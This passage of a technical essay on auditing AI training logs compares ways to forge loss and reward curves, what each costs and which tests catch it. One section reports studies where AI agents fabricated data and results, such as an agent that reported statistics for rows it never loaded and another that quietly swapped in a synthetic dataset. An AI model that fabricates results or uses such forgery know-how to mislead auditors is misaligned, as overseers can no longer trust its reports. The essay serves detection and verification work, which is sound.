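The auditor would then have to judge the trend, which is easier to fake in a reward curve than in a loss curve. A forged loss curve has to start near ln V, where V is the vocabulary size, respond to the learning rate, and end close to the loss a scaling law predicts. A reward curve can start almost anywhere, and how fast and how high it rises depends on training details that few outsiders could reproduce. If the scores come from a learned reward model, the forger doesn't have to simulate binary rewards either.

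The data-order test for loss curves also works on rewards if a reference model of similar ability attempts the declared prompts. In the example where the model solves half of the prompts 20% of the time and the other half 80%, the choice of prompts accounts for 90% of the noise in the average reward. The test becomes much stronger if the developer also recorded the number of successes on each prompt, because a fabricator's simulated difficulties would not match those of the real problems.

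## What it costs to produce a convincing false curve

A false curve that contains more real training passes more tests but takes more computing to produce. A forger can generate a curve from a formula and added noise in less than a second, or carry out a second, genuine run and submit its log. Some forgeries between these extremes are far more convincing than the small amount of computing they use would suggest.

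### The computing a forger avoids

By the 6·N·D rule, training a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens takes

6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Training a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, or 490,000 times as many. The table's figures are based on an assumed chip speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

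| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50 minutes |
| 700 million | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 41 hours |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,080 hours |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 408,000 hours |

The cost falls quickly with model size because, as Bergsma and colleagues point out, a model a tenth of the size also needs only a tenth of the data, and so a hundredth of the compute. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the smallest run costs less than $2 and the largest about $817,000.

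How much of this cost a forger wants to avoid depends on the motive. A contractor who bills a client for the 70-billion-parameter training run but never runs it keeps the $817,000. A developer hiding a different run isn't trying to save money and may be willing to pay for a decoy.

### A formula with added noise

Forging a convincing loss curve takes almost no compute, but the forger has to know what a real one looks like. Published formulas and public logs now provide much of that knowledge, so a careful forgery would pass most tests of the curve's overall shape and noise level.

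A false curve would do worse on tests that tie the noise to particular batches, prompts or restarts, or to the gradient norm. The data-order test takes the most computation to beat, because the forger has to run some model on the declared text to learn which batches were hard. Running a model without training it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so putting a 100-million-parameter model through 1.4 trillion tokens takes 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 194 hours on one chip. The real run takes 2,100 times as much computation.

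An auditor may be able to detect noise borrowed from a small model, because it would probably track a small reference model more closely than a large one. A genuine log from a 70-billion-parameter model should track the large one more closely.

### Curves from a generative model

A forger can also fit a model to public logs to capture what real curves have in common. Researchers already build such models for honest purposes. *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* (Yan, White and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that takes a neural-network design and returns an artificial learning curve. Programs that search for good designs can then be tested without training each network.

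They compressed each real curve to a few numbers (six worked best for one collection), which kept the trend and removed much of the noise. One model learned to predict these numbers from the design, and another estimated how much noise to add back. Because they had only one or a few curves for most designs, they had to assume the noise was normally distributed.

Yan and colleagues checked generated curves for a best accuracy unusually far above the final accuracy, using a cut-off that 5% of real curves exceeded. In two collections, 7.02% and 10.14% of the generated curves exceeded it. This difference is nearly useless for judging a single curve, because a test that flagged every curve above the cut-off would catch at most about 10% of forgeries and wrongly flag 5% of honest runs.

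The noise model was strongest for a collection with about 60,000 training curves. Someone forging the log of a very large run has far fewer comparable curves to learn from. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 19,650 runs in the public tracking projects of open training efforts, but few developers publish logs of models with tens of billions of parameters.

Newer work uses more varied noise. In *ICICLE*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) trained a network with 1.28 million parameters entirely on artificial curves to predict how partial curves will continue. They gave these curves noise with occasional extreme values, rounded the results to a grid, and made some curves collapse and recover. On three collections of real curves, the network helped choose which runs to continue about as well as a predictor more than ten times its size.

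The artificial curves only need to resemble real ones closely enough to be useful for training, which is easier than fooling an auditor. During a simulated collapse, for example, the curve stays at a constant value with no noise, which no real loss spike would do.

### How well models can continue a curve

Being able to predict how a run continues would help a forger invent the rest of it. Zhao and colleagues tested this ability by giving forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real runs and asking for the value at eight later points. Language models also saw each run's settings, its description and parts of its code. A skill score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect.

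The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves. LC-PFN, a small network trained on artificial curves, scored 0.62 without any information about the experiment. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, general-purpose time-series models released in 2025, scored at most 0.46 on pretraining runs. Rewards were harder to predict. On reinforcement-learning runs, the best language model scored 0.43, and the best method that only extended the curve scored 0.13.

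Predictions were much more accurate with access to similar runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol also had three complete curves from related runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Another predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same set of experiments, but only 0.28 when it didn't. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its network, trained on 144 configurations of open models, predicts far ahead with low error, but a version of it scored only 0.35 on Zhao and colleagues' pretraining runs and 0.15 on their fine-tuning runs. A generator fitted to public logs may therefore do poorly on an unusual run, and a developer with a large private archive has an advantage.

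These scores measure how well a model predicts the trend, not whether its noise looks real. A forger's trend can also be wrong as long as it is believable. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts for Marin's pretraining runs were off by 0.108 on average, even with related runs to consult, including some from the same experiments. Repeated honest runs usually finish within a few thousandths of each other, so an auditor would notice an error of that size by comparing the curve with a close reference run, but might miss it without one.

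### A small real run, rescaled

Curve collapse lets a forger train a small model and stretch its loss curve to imitate a large one, if the settings that control the curve's shape match. The trend then comes from real training, so the curve should respond correctly to the learning-rate schedule. The forger can take the final loss from a scaling law.

The 50-minute run is a poor starting point because Bu and colleagues recommend models with at least 2 billion parameters for their version of collapse. Training one on 40 billion tokens takes 333 hours on one chip. That is 400 times as long as the 50-minute run, but still less than a thousandth of the compute the real run would take.

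Rescaling also makes the start of the curve wrong. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the Chinchilla formula gives a final loss of 3.44 for the 100-million-parameter model and 1.97 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Multiplying the smaller model's whole curve by 1.97/3.44 gives the right final loss, but it also lowers the starting loss from 10.8 to 6.2. The starting loss shouldn't depend on the model's size, so the forger would have to replace the start of the curve.

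Noise is a bigger problem for the forger. With batches of 4 million tokens, the large run has 350,000 steps. If the small run spread its 2 billion tokens over as many steps, each batch would hold fewer than three sequences of 2,000 tokens, and the noise would be about 0.3, compared with 0.011 for a batch of 2,000 sequences. With larger batches, the small run would have too few steps. In practice the forger has to smooth the curve and invent new noise, so the result has the same weaknesses as a curve generated from a formula when tested for data order and links between columns. The forger would also have to invent spikes and restarts.

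### A genuine run used as a decoy

The developer can instead carry out a run of the declared kind and submit its log as the log of the actual run. That log will pass every test that examines only the curve. If the developer also hands over the checkpoints from the substitute run, re-executing part of it will succeed too. Nguyen and colleagues note that their protocol has this gap and suggest requiring the last checked weights to match the submitted model.

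Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that faking an experiment with a compute-heavy script takes most of the work of real research. That should deter a researcher who wants to avoid the work, but it is less of a deterrent for the developer of the patent translator. If a 700-million-parameter translator is believable, the decoy takes 41 chip-hours, while the hidden agent may have taken 400,000.

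Faking a curve becomes harder when the auditor asks how the chips were used. A 41-hour run can't explain 400,000 chip-hours, so the developer would have to declare a much larger run. Carrying out that run would take roughly another 400,000 chip-hours, on chips the auditor doesn't know about. The developer could invent the curve instead, but tests of noise, schedule and data order could then detect the fabrication.

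A developer who already has a suitable log pays nothing. The main risk is that the auditor has seen the same log before.

### A partial fill

A forger who stops a run early saves computing in proportion to the part left out. Skipping the last 10% of the 70-billion-parameter run saves about 41,000 chip-hours. The forger can also learn from the genuine part how large the noise should be, which number format the software used and how the columns move together. Nguyen and colleagues found in their experiments that even simple filler was hard to detect from training statistics.

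The end of a loss curve is awkward to invent because the learning rate usually falls there, which lowers the loss. A forger who stops training early can calculate the expected drop, but the model will not have improved to match. In the worked example for the multi-power law, a model whose training stopped just before the decay would have a loss 0.127 higher than the forged curve shows. An auditor who can test the delivered model would easily find this gap.

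The end of a reward curve may be easier to fill in. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a formula to the first 30% of training steps for models learning mathematics, and the formula closely matched the rest. Zhao and colleagues' low scores on rewards suggest that many runs are less regular, but irregularity also makes the true ending harder for an auditor to predict.

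### The classes compared

The table uses the 70-billion-parameter run as its example and assumes a competent forger.

| Forgery | Chip time | Knowledge needed | Tests it should pass | Tests it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with added noise | Seconds, or about 200 hours to imitate hard batches | High | Starting loss, digits, schedule, final loss, size of noise | Data order, linked columns, repeated steps after a restart |
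| Generative model fitted to public logs | Little, because the networks are small | Moderate | General shape and noise, links present in the training logs | Data order, number format, effects of unusual settings |
| Small real run, rescaled | 50 minutes to 333 hours | Moderate | Schedule, final loss, curve collapse | Starting loss, noise, data order, restarts |
| Genuine run of the declared kind | 408,000 hours, or none for an old log | Low | Every test of the curve alone | Comparison with the submitted model or chip records |
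| Partial fill of the last 10% | 367,500 hours | Moderate | Most tests of the curve's overall shape and noise | Late drop, data order in the filled part, loss of the delivered model |

A forger can combine methods, using a 2-billion-parameter run for the trend and a 100-million-parameter model to find the hard batches. This would take about 530 chip-hours, or 0.13% of the compute needed for the real run. Compute is then no longer much of an obstacle, and the remaining difficulty is making all the parts of the record agree.

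### How AI agents lower the skill required

Language models can now supply some of the knowledge a forger lacks. Zhao and colleagues trained small models in pairs, one with a code change that took effect after the first 20% of the run and one without it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly chose the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. A forger who doesn't understand a declared setting could ask a model how that setting should affect the curve.

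Agents also invent results without being asked, often when an experiment fails. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *MLR-Bench* that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The sample was small; *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports the figure as eight of ten tasks given to Claude Code. In earth science, *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents that filled variables named as model output with random numbers when a download failed.

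*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models tasks they could not complete honestly. When data were missing, all seven generated substitutes. One file had column headings but no data, yet Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave detailed statistics for them. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, although the models still created synthetic data just as often. Some models also invented supporting records, which would be more useful to a forger than a curve alone.

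Other studies suggest that pure invention is less common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) includes a case of an agent making up input data for a meta-analysis, but describes this type of failure as rare. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in papers written by agents back to the agents' files. About four in five unsupported numbers were real results from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these errors. A curve transplanted from another run could pass the same kind of check.

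These studies assessed papers and reports and did not run statistical tests on invented loss curves, so they don't measure how well an agent can forge a training log. They do show that plausible numbers take little effort to produce. Keita and Homan illustrate this with two tables of results for the same experiment, asking readers to identify the real one before revealing that both are invented.

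Requiring more documents makes fabrication more work, but the documents are only as trustworthy as they are hard to forge. *Position* (2026) proposes that researchers submit experiment logs and learning curves with their papers, so that reviewers can check them against the reported results. Keita and Homan object that researchers control their own logs and can change them before anyone else sees them.

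### The limit on any test

If a forger can draw curves from exactly the same probability distribution as honest runs of the declared kind, any test will flag forged and honest curves equally often and do no better than guessing. A genuine decoy run draws from that same distribution, so no improvement in curve forensics will expose the decoy from its curve alone.

For imperfect forgeries, the limit depends on the total variation distance, V, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the honest and forged distributions assign to the same event. For example, if 30% of honest runs and 40% of forged ones have more than three spikes, V is at least 0.1. V is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no curves in common.

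A test flagging a curve is also an event. If a test has a false-positive rate of x, it can therefore catch at most a share x + V of the forgeries, and never more than all of them. Averaging this maximum over every false-positive rate from 0 to 1 gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2

If the total variation distance V between honest and forged curves is 0.1, a detector's AUC can't exceed 0.595. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs can then catch at most 15% of forgeries. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) credits the AUC bound to Sadasivan and colleagues, who derived it for AI-generated text, but the same mathematics applies to curves.

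### Why imperfect forgeries remain detectable

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a small difference between two distributions becomes detectable with enough samples. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/V², where V is the distance between the distributions for a single sample. Their example is a social-media account with many posts, but a training log also contains thousands of noisy values.

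If a forger makes normally distributed noise 5% too large, V is about 0.024 for a single step, so no test can have an AUC above 0.524. Over 10,000 independent steps, the auditor can measure the noise to within about 0.7%. The 5% error is seven times that, so the auditor can detect it if they know the correct noise level precisely enough. More data would not help against a genuine decoy, because V stays at 0 however long the log is.

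Forgers rarely know exactly how honest curves are distributed. Even an insider may have to guess how much a second run of a very large model would differ from the first. But the auditor faces the same uncertainty. Honest training logs vary with the developer, data and software, and a test that allows for all of this variation will miss more forgeries. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes a similar problem with student essays, where the maker of a detector can collect as much AI-written text as it wants but doesn't know how each honest student writes.

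The auditor gains more by asking for additional columns. A forger might generate the loss and the gradient norm separately, each with noise realistic enough that neither column looks suspicious by itself. If the noise in the two columns is normal and has a correlation of 0.5 in real runs, both values will be on the same side of their trends in two thirds of steps. In the forgery, this will happen in only half. Over 1,000 steps, the auditor would expect about 667 matches and find about 500, a difference of more than ten standard deviations.

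A new column cannot lower V, because the auditor can ignore it. Validation losses, token counts, losses from individual chips and restart records all have to agree with the main curve and with one another. A generative model can learn these relationships if public logs contain them, but many logs record only a few quantities.

The forger also has to submit the curve before knowing every test the auditor will use. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' filler had enough added noise to evade their check for repeated data, which looked for steps that nearly matched the step one pass earlier. The same filler would still fail the correlation test for copied noise.

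Publishing a test makes it easier for forgers to beat. If one invented curve in 20 passes, a forger who can run the test privately needs 20 attempts on average, and each takes almost no effort. The auditor can make this rehearsal harder by keeping some reference runs private, or by waiting until the developer has handed over the log to choose which batches to check.

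## How detectors have performed in experiments

Few researchers have forged training logs and then counted how many a detector caught. In SciCheck, the experiment closest to an auditor's situation, Nguyen and colleagues cheated on thousands of small training runs in known ways.

### Detectors that look for unusual steps

Nguyen and colleagues used three kinds of network, each with between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. One classified data from particle physics, one distinguished photographs of cats and dogs, and one learned to reproduce handwritten digits. Across 2,700 runs, some trainers were honest, while others flipped the signs of some of the gradient's entries at every step, trained on partly corrupted data, or stopped early and filled in the rest of the log. Each kind of cheating had three levels, affecting 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, data or steps.

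The detectors used 15 or 16 statistics from each training step, including the loss, its change since the previous step, the gradient norm and several measures of how the gradient's entries were distributed. A verifier did a reference training run with the declared settings and fitted three detectors to the statistics from that run. The main one, an Anomaly Transformer, is a neural network that learns how each step normally relates to the steps around it. The other two, an Isolation Forest and a One-Class SVM, are standard methods for finding data points unlike the ones they were fitted to.

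These detectors never exceeded an AUC of 0.56 on the filled-in runs. The Anomaly Transformer worked well on corrupted data, with an AUC of 0.98 for the physics network and 1.00 for the digit network. Corrupted data alter the statistics throughout a run, but the filler was a slightly altered copy of genuine steps, so each step looked normal.

A simpler check worked well against sign flipping because Nguyen and colleagues could calculate what that attack does. They defined the effective signal as

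η = (mean of the gradient's entries)² / (mean of their squares)

Flipping an entry's sign doesn't change its square, so the denominator of η stays the same. Flipping a share s of the entries at random multiplies the mean by 1 − 2s and η by (1 − 2s)². Flipping 10% of the entries leaves 64% of the effective signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. The check rejected runs with less than 40% of the verifier's effective signal. It caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped. With 10% flipped, it caught 29% of the runs for one network and none for the other two. It can't detect filler, whose effective signal comes from real training.

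The check for copied steps never flagged a run because its tolerance was too small. It counted a step as a copy only if its distance from the step one pass earlier was at most 2% of the usual distance between neighbouring steps, but the forger added noise of about 10%.

### Why three failures don't settle the matter

Those results show that these three detectors failed to detect the filler, not that every detector would. The Anomaly Transformer examined 30 steps at a time, but one pass through the data took between about 170 and 1,300 steps, so a copied step and its original never appeared in the same window. The other two detectors looked for unusual individual steps, so they couldn't detect repetition either.

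A detector built to find repetition would probably have done much better. The copying check should have caught most of this filler if its tolerance had been raised from 2% to 20%, and the correlation test for copied noise should have caught most of it too. The theoretical limit on detection doesn't apply to such a forgery, because honest runs don't repeat their noise. Nguyen and colleagues also report a single learning rate of 0.001 for all their models, so their logs may not have had a late drop in loss that the filler would have failed to reproduce.

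The experiment may also have been too easy for the detectors, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of filling in a log and their forger didn't adapt after seeing which tests the verifier used. It is unclear how the results carry over to language models, since the largest network had about 500,000 parameters and each type of network learned from only one dataset.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence against relying on generic statistics. It found that an earlier method of proving who had trained a model, based only on statistics of the training record, was insecure.

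### Re-running random segments

SciCheck's second layer repeats parts of the training run instead of testing whether the numbers look natural. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves the weights at the start and end of each one, along with the optimiser's state and the list of batches. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of these files, so any later change to them can be detected. The verifier then picks segments at random, loads each starting checkpoint, repeats the 50 steps and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

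The forger in the experiment had no real weights for the skipped steps, so the start and end checkpoints of a fabricated segment were identical. Any such segment failed when the verifier re-ran it, because real training moves the weights. A forged run could pass only if all the random picks missed the fabricated part. If a share s of the run is fabricated and the verifier picks k segments,

probability of passing ≤ (1 − s)^k

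The measured results with 10 segments were close to this.

| Share of the run filled in | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured, across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the photograph network, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier's random picks missed the fabricated part by chance. The other run passed because of a flaw in the formula. The verifier picked the segment in which training had stopped, but 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine, so the mismatch was small enough to pass.

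To catch at least 95% of runs with a tenth of their steps fabricated, the verifier must check k segments, where (0.9)^k is at most 0.05. That requires 29 segments, since checking 28 would still miss 5.2% of these runs. Catching 95% of runs with only 1% of their steps fabricated requires 299 segments.

The number of segments to re-run doesn't depend on the length of the run, which makes the method attractive for large models. In the 70-billion-parameter example, re-running 29 segments would repeat 1,450 of the 350,000 steps, or 0.4%, and use roughly 1,700 chip-hours, compared with 408,000 for the original run. Re-running 299 segments would take about 17,400 chip-hours.

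Storage is a bigger obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer delete unneeded checkpoints after every pass through the data, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But a language model may see most of its training text only once, so a single pass could be the entire run. The developer would have to publish fingerprints and delete checkpoints at much shorter intervals.

If the verifier reveals its random picks gradually and the trainer knows there will be exactly 10, the trainer can fabricate everything after the tenth without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each segment its own independent chance of selection, so that the trainer learns nothing about later picks from earlier ones.

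Re-running segments is much better at finding large gaps than small changes. A trainer who tampers with one segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, will escape detection unless the verifier picks that segment. In the experiment, the chance of picking it was between 1.5% and 12%. Nguyen and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had constructed false records that passed re-execution and took less computation than honest training. They didn't test their own system against such forgeries.

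Most of SciCheck's accuracy came from the re-runs. With both layers, it caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, and the only runs it missed were filled-in ones. The re-runs alone did equally well for two networks and slightly better for the photograph network, where the statistical layer added false alarms. The statistical layer was also slower because it needed a full reference run. The whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, although re-running 10 segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

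### How closely a re-run should match

An honest re-run rarely reproduces the saved weights exactly, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit at ten times the largest error in re-runs of the verifier's own training. For the photograph network, the limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where an error of 1 means the saved weights differed from the re-run's weights by as much as the re-run had moved them. A limit of 0.84 would allow a lot of subtle tampering. Even with these limits, 3% of honest runs of the photograph network failed.

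Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors more carefully. They repeated single training steps on small networks of at most 5.7 million parameters and recorded how far the new weights were from the saved ones. For a network that recognises digits, the largest error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. Using bfloat16 for part of the arithmetic made errors up to a thousand times larger.

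In a different kind of forgery, a developer keeps the genuine checkpoints but claims that other training examples produced them. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest errors in two of the number formats and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, so an auditor who knows the normal error could easily tell them apart. The gap was smaller and less consistent when the forger replaced only one example in a batch.

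The normal error between re-runs depends on the hardware. With settings that force the chip to do its arithmetic in a fixed order, re-runs on the same type of chip matched exactly, while re-runs on a different type had errors of about 10⁻⁶. An auditor who measured 10⁻⁸ on one chip and used that as the limit could therefore reject an honest record from another. Other researchers have argued that a verifier should accept no error, which Suliman and colleagues consider unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available. It would be safer to measure the normal error on the developer's type of chip, with the declared software and number format, before looking at the disputed segments.

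### Carelessly invented numbers

Statistical detectors do much better when the forger hasn't copied real data. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested a detector on the results tables of 1,012 real computer-science papers and 976 papers they had GPT-4o write about experiments that never took place. The detector had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.66 for three doctoral students who tried to identify the invented tables by eye.

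Columns in the invented tables were more often in order than those in real tables, the same values came up more often, and the numbers had fewer decimal places. Real tables contained more of the uneven gains and trade-offs that experiments tend to produce. A language model can easily imitate a results table's headings, but it has no experiment to make the numbers depend on one another. The human forgers in Hartgerink and colleagues' Stroop experiment had a similar problem when they chose the spread of their data.

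However, the detector may have learned patterns typical of GPT-4o's output as much as signs of fabrication. A version that used only the shape of the tables, such as their numbers of rows and columns, had an AUC of 0.963. A version that used only the mismatch between the wording and the numbers, which Huang and colleagues consider their most important signal, had an AUC between 0.637 and 0.794.

When Huang and colleagues tested the full detector on papers written by a newer model, GPT-5.2, the AUC fell to 0.883. At a threshold an auditor might use, which wrongly flags about 5% of real papers, the detection rate fell from 93.3% for GPT-4o papers to 21.8% for GPT-5.2 papers. The same could happen to a detector for training curves if its designers test it on forgeries from one program and the next forger uses another. Huang and colleagues describe their method as a way to choose papers for closer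 review, and say it isn't evidence of misconduct by itself.

A study of invented medical data shows how quickly a forger can improve after learning what the tests look for. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for 12 datasets from fictional trials of eye treatments. The datasets failed 103 of 304 checks. Some patients' names didn't match their gender, some ages were wrong, and baseline visits took place on weekends. Measurements that should have been related had almost no correlation.

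The researchers then built a custom version of GPT-4o with detailed instructions for avoiding such mistakes. Four of its 12 datasets passed as authentic, and the 12 together failed only 14 of the 304 checks. If every check had a 5% false-positive rate, honest data would fail about 15. That comparison is rough, because honest data should almost never fail some of the checks, such as the one on patients' ages. All the datasets were synthetic, so the experiment did not measure how many honest datasets would have failed.

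Careless fabrication is easier to detect because it leaves out relationships the forger didn't think about, such as the link between loss and gradient norm in a training log. Detectors lose a test each time the forger learns about one of these relationships. SciCheck's forger avoided most of the work of learning them by copying genuine records, which already had the correct relationships.

### Partners who stop training

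Researchers in federated learning have studied a similar kind of cheating for years. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them. A "free-rider" sends made-up updates and receives the shared model without doing the training.

Simple free-riders are fairly easy to find. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) ran experiments that each had five participants, including one free-rider that had very little data and duplicated it to match the others. The free-rider didn't try to imitate honest updates, and the method identified it with high accuracy in the middle and later parts of training.

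Participants in federated learning who start honestly and cheat later are harder to catch, and they resemble a developer who fabricates the end of a run. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, examined an earlier detector that added up evidence across all training rounds. When free-riders behaved honestly for just the first two rounds, the evidence from those rounds could keep the detector from catching their later cheating. Judging each round separately helped in many cases, but some imitations still went undetected.

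If only the last 10% of a training log is false, the oddities in that part have little effect on an average over the whole run. An auditor should therefore test separate stretches as well as the whole run, especially the end and any stretch next to a gap or restart.

Nakamura's own detector simulates the updates that known kinds of free-rider would send and looks for participants whose updates resemble the simulated ones. It also compares the participants with one another. Nakamura scored it with F1, which combines the share of free-riders caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average F1 was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. It was 0.861 in the other, mainly because an honest participant happened to resemble the simulated free-riders in one of five repetitions.

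These results don't carry over directly to training curves, because the server has two advantages an auditor usually lacks. It receives weights as well as summary numbers, and it can compare several participants who started the round from the same model. Simulating forgeries is still useful for auditors, who could stop some honest reference runs early, fill in the missing parts by every method they can think of, and measure which tests detect the fabricated parts.

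### When most flagged runs are honest

Nguyen and colleagues aimed to limit the false-positive rate of SciCheck's statistical layer to 5%. They chose its thresholds using two sets of runs with different random seeds, then tested them on a third set. There, it rejected 5.2% of honest runs for the physics network, 6.7% for the photograph network and 9.6% for the digit network. For each type of network, most of the excess came from one verifier whose single reference run was unusual. Using several reference runs would probably help.

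The table shows how much a flag is worth if a test catches half of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5.2% of honest runs.

| Share of all runs forged | Forged runs flagged, per 1,000 | Honest runs flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flagged runs that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 51 | 9% |
| 10% | 50 | 47 | 52% |
| 44% | 220 | 29 | 88% |

The last row is plausible. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 clinical trials and found false data in 44% of them. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for training logs. The lower rows better describe the situation of an auditor who already has reason to doubt a developer than that of one who screens every log.

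The calculation is easier in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of forgeries caught / share of honest runs flagged)

If a detector catches half the forgeries and wrongly flags 5.2% of genuine results, a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by 9.6. A flag from Huang and colleagues' table detector would multiply them by about 17 for GPT-4o papers but only 4 for GPT-5.2 papers. If 1% of papers were fabricated, fabrications would make up about 15% of flagged papers in the GPT-4o case and 4% in the GPT-5.2 case.

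The assumption that a detector catches half the forgeries is also generous for filled-in logs. If the scores of honest and forged runs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.56 catches about 8% of forgeries at a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of runs are forged, a run flagged by that detector has about a 1.5% chance of being forged.

If 1% of all runs are forged, the test in the first row would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% for half of the runs it flags to be forged. If a test flags none of n honest runs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An auditor would therefore need about 600 honest runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is no higher than 0.5%. That is feasible with tiny networks, but no developer has 600 comparable runs of a 70-billion-parameter model.

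### Running many tests on the same log

Running more tests catches more forgeries, but it can make each flag less informative. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are forged, and an auditor catches 8 of them with seven independent tests, up from 5 with one. If each test has a false-positive rate of 5.2%, the seven tests together would also flag about 309 honest runs, so fewer than 3% of the flagged runs would be forged.

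Splitting a log into stretches causes the same problem. An 18,000-step log has 180 stretches of 100 steps, and a 5% test on each would flag about nine of them in an honest run. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the auditor has to divide the 5% by 180. For a normally distributed measure, that means ignoring anything less than about 3.6 standard deviations from what the auditor expected, so small irregularities will go unnoticed. An auditor who decides in advance to examine only the last tenth of the run can use a less strict threshold.

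Another option is to act only when a log fails at least two tests. With seven independent 5% tests, about 4.4% of honest runs fail at least two, compared with 30% that fail at least one. But tests of training curves are often not independent. If a developer smoothed a log and forgot to mention it, the log can fail three tests for that one reason, because the noise will be too small, neighbouring values will correlate, and the fluctuations may no longer match the declared batches. The auditor can measure this overlap by running all the tests on honest logs, including smoothed and badly documented ones, and counting how often several tests fail on the same log.

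### What to ask for after a flag

A flag gives the auditor a reason to ask for records that are harder to invent. *Can I trust this paper?* reports that the journal editor T. Miyakawa asked for the raw data behind 41 submitted papers whose results looked suspiciously good. The authors withdrew 21 of the papers, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were incomplete or didn't match the results. This shows that a request for data can resolve cases that a suspicious-looking result can't, although the 40 papers weren't necessarily fraudulent, since some of their authors may have been honest but disorganised.

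Experiments with AI research agents also suggest that fuller records help auditors find errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the claims of an AI system that records every analysis it runs. An AI auditor with access to the full record identified the errors with an F1 of 0.965. In a separate test, the share of reported findings that matched the inserted errors was nine times higher when people had the help of such an auditor than when they had only the paper and code. However, the underlying records were genuine, and a dishonest developer could forge records as well as claims.

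*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that in one of 20 runs, an AI research system replaced the dataset it had been given with a synthetic one. The finished paper didn't mention this, but the system's log recorded both the change and the reason for it, which was to make training faster.

The auditor should first ask how the developer recorded the training curve. A line of logging code or a smoothing setting may explain the anomaly within minutes. If it doesn't, the auditor should then request the original files, including the losses from individual chips, the gradient norms, the restart records and any abandoned branches. The auditor can also ask for the exact batches used in the suspicious stretch and run the data-order test on them.

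The strongest follow-up is to re-run segments of training from saved checkpoints. Suppose the auditor re-runs 10 random segments from each of the 56 flagged runs in the first row of the table, and a tenth of the steps in each forged run were filled in. About 3.3 of the 5 forged runs should fail. If honest runs fail 3% of the time, as in SciCheck's photograph network, about 1.5 of the 51 honest runs will also fail. Roughly two thirds of the runs that fail both checks would then be forged, compared with 9% of the runs flagged by the first check.

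If the statistical test flags particular steps, the auditor can re-run those steps to check the suspicion directly, instead of relying on a random sample to include them. A few random segments from elsewhere in the run are still worth checking, in case the test missed another false stretch.

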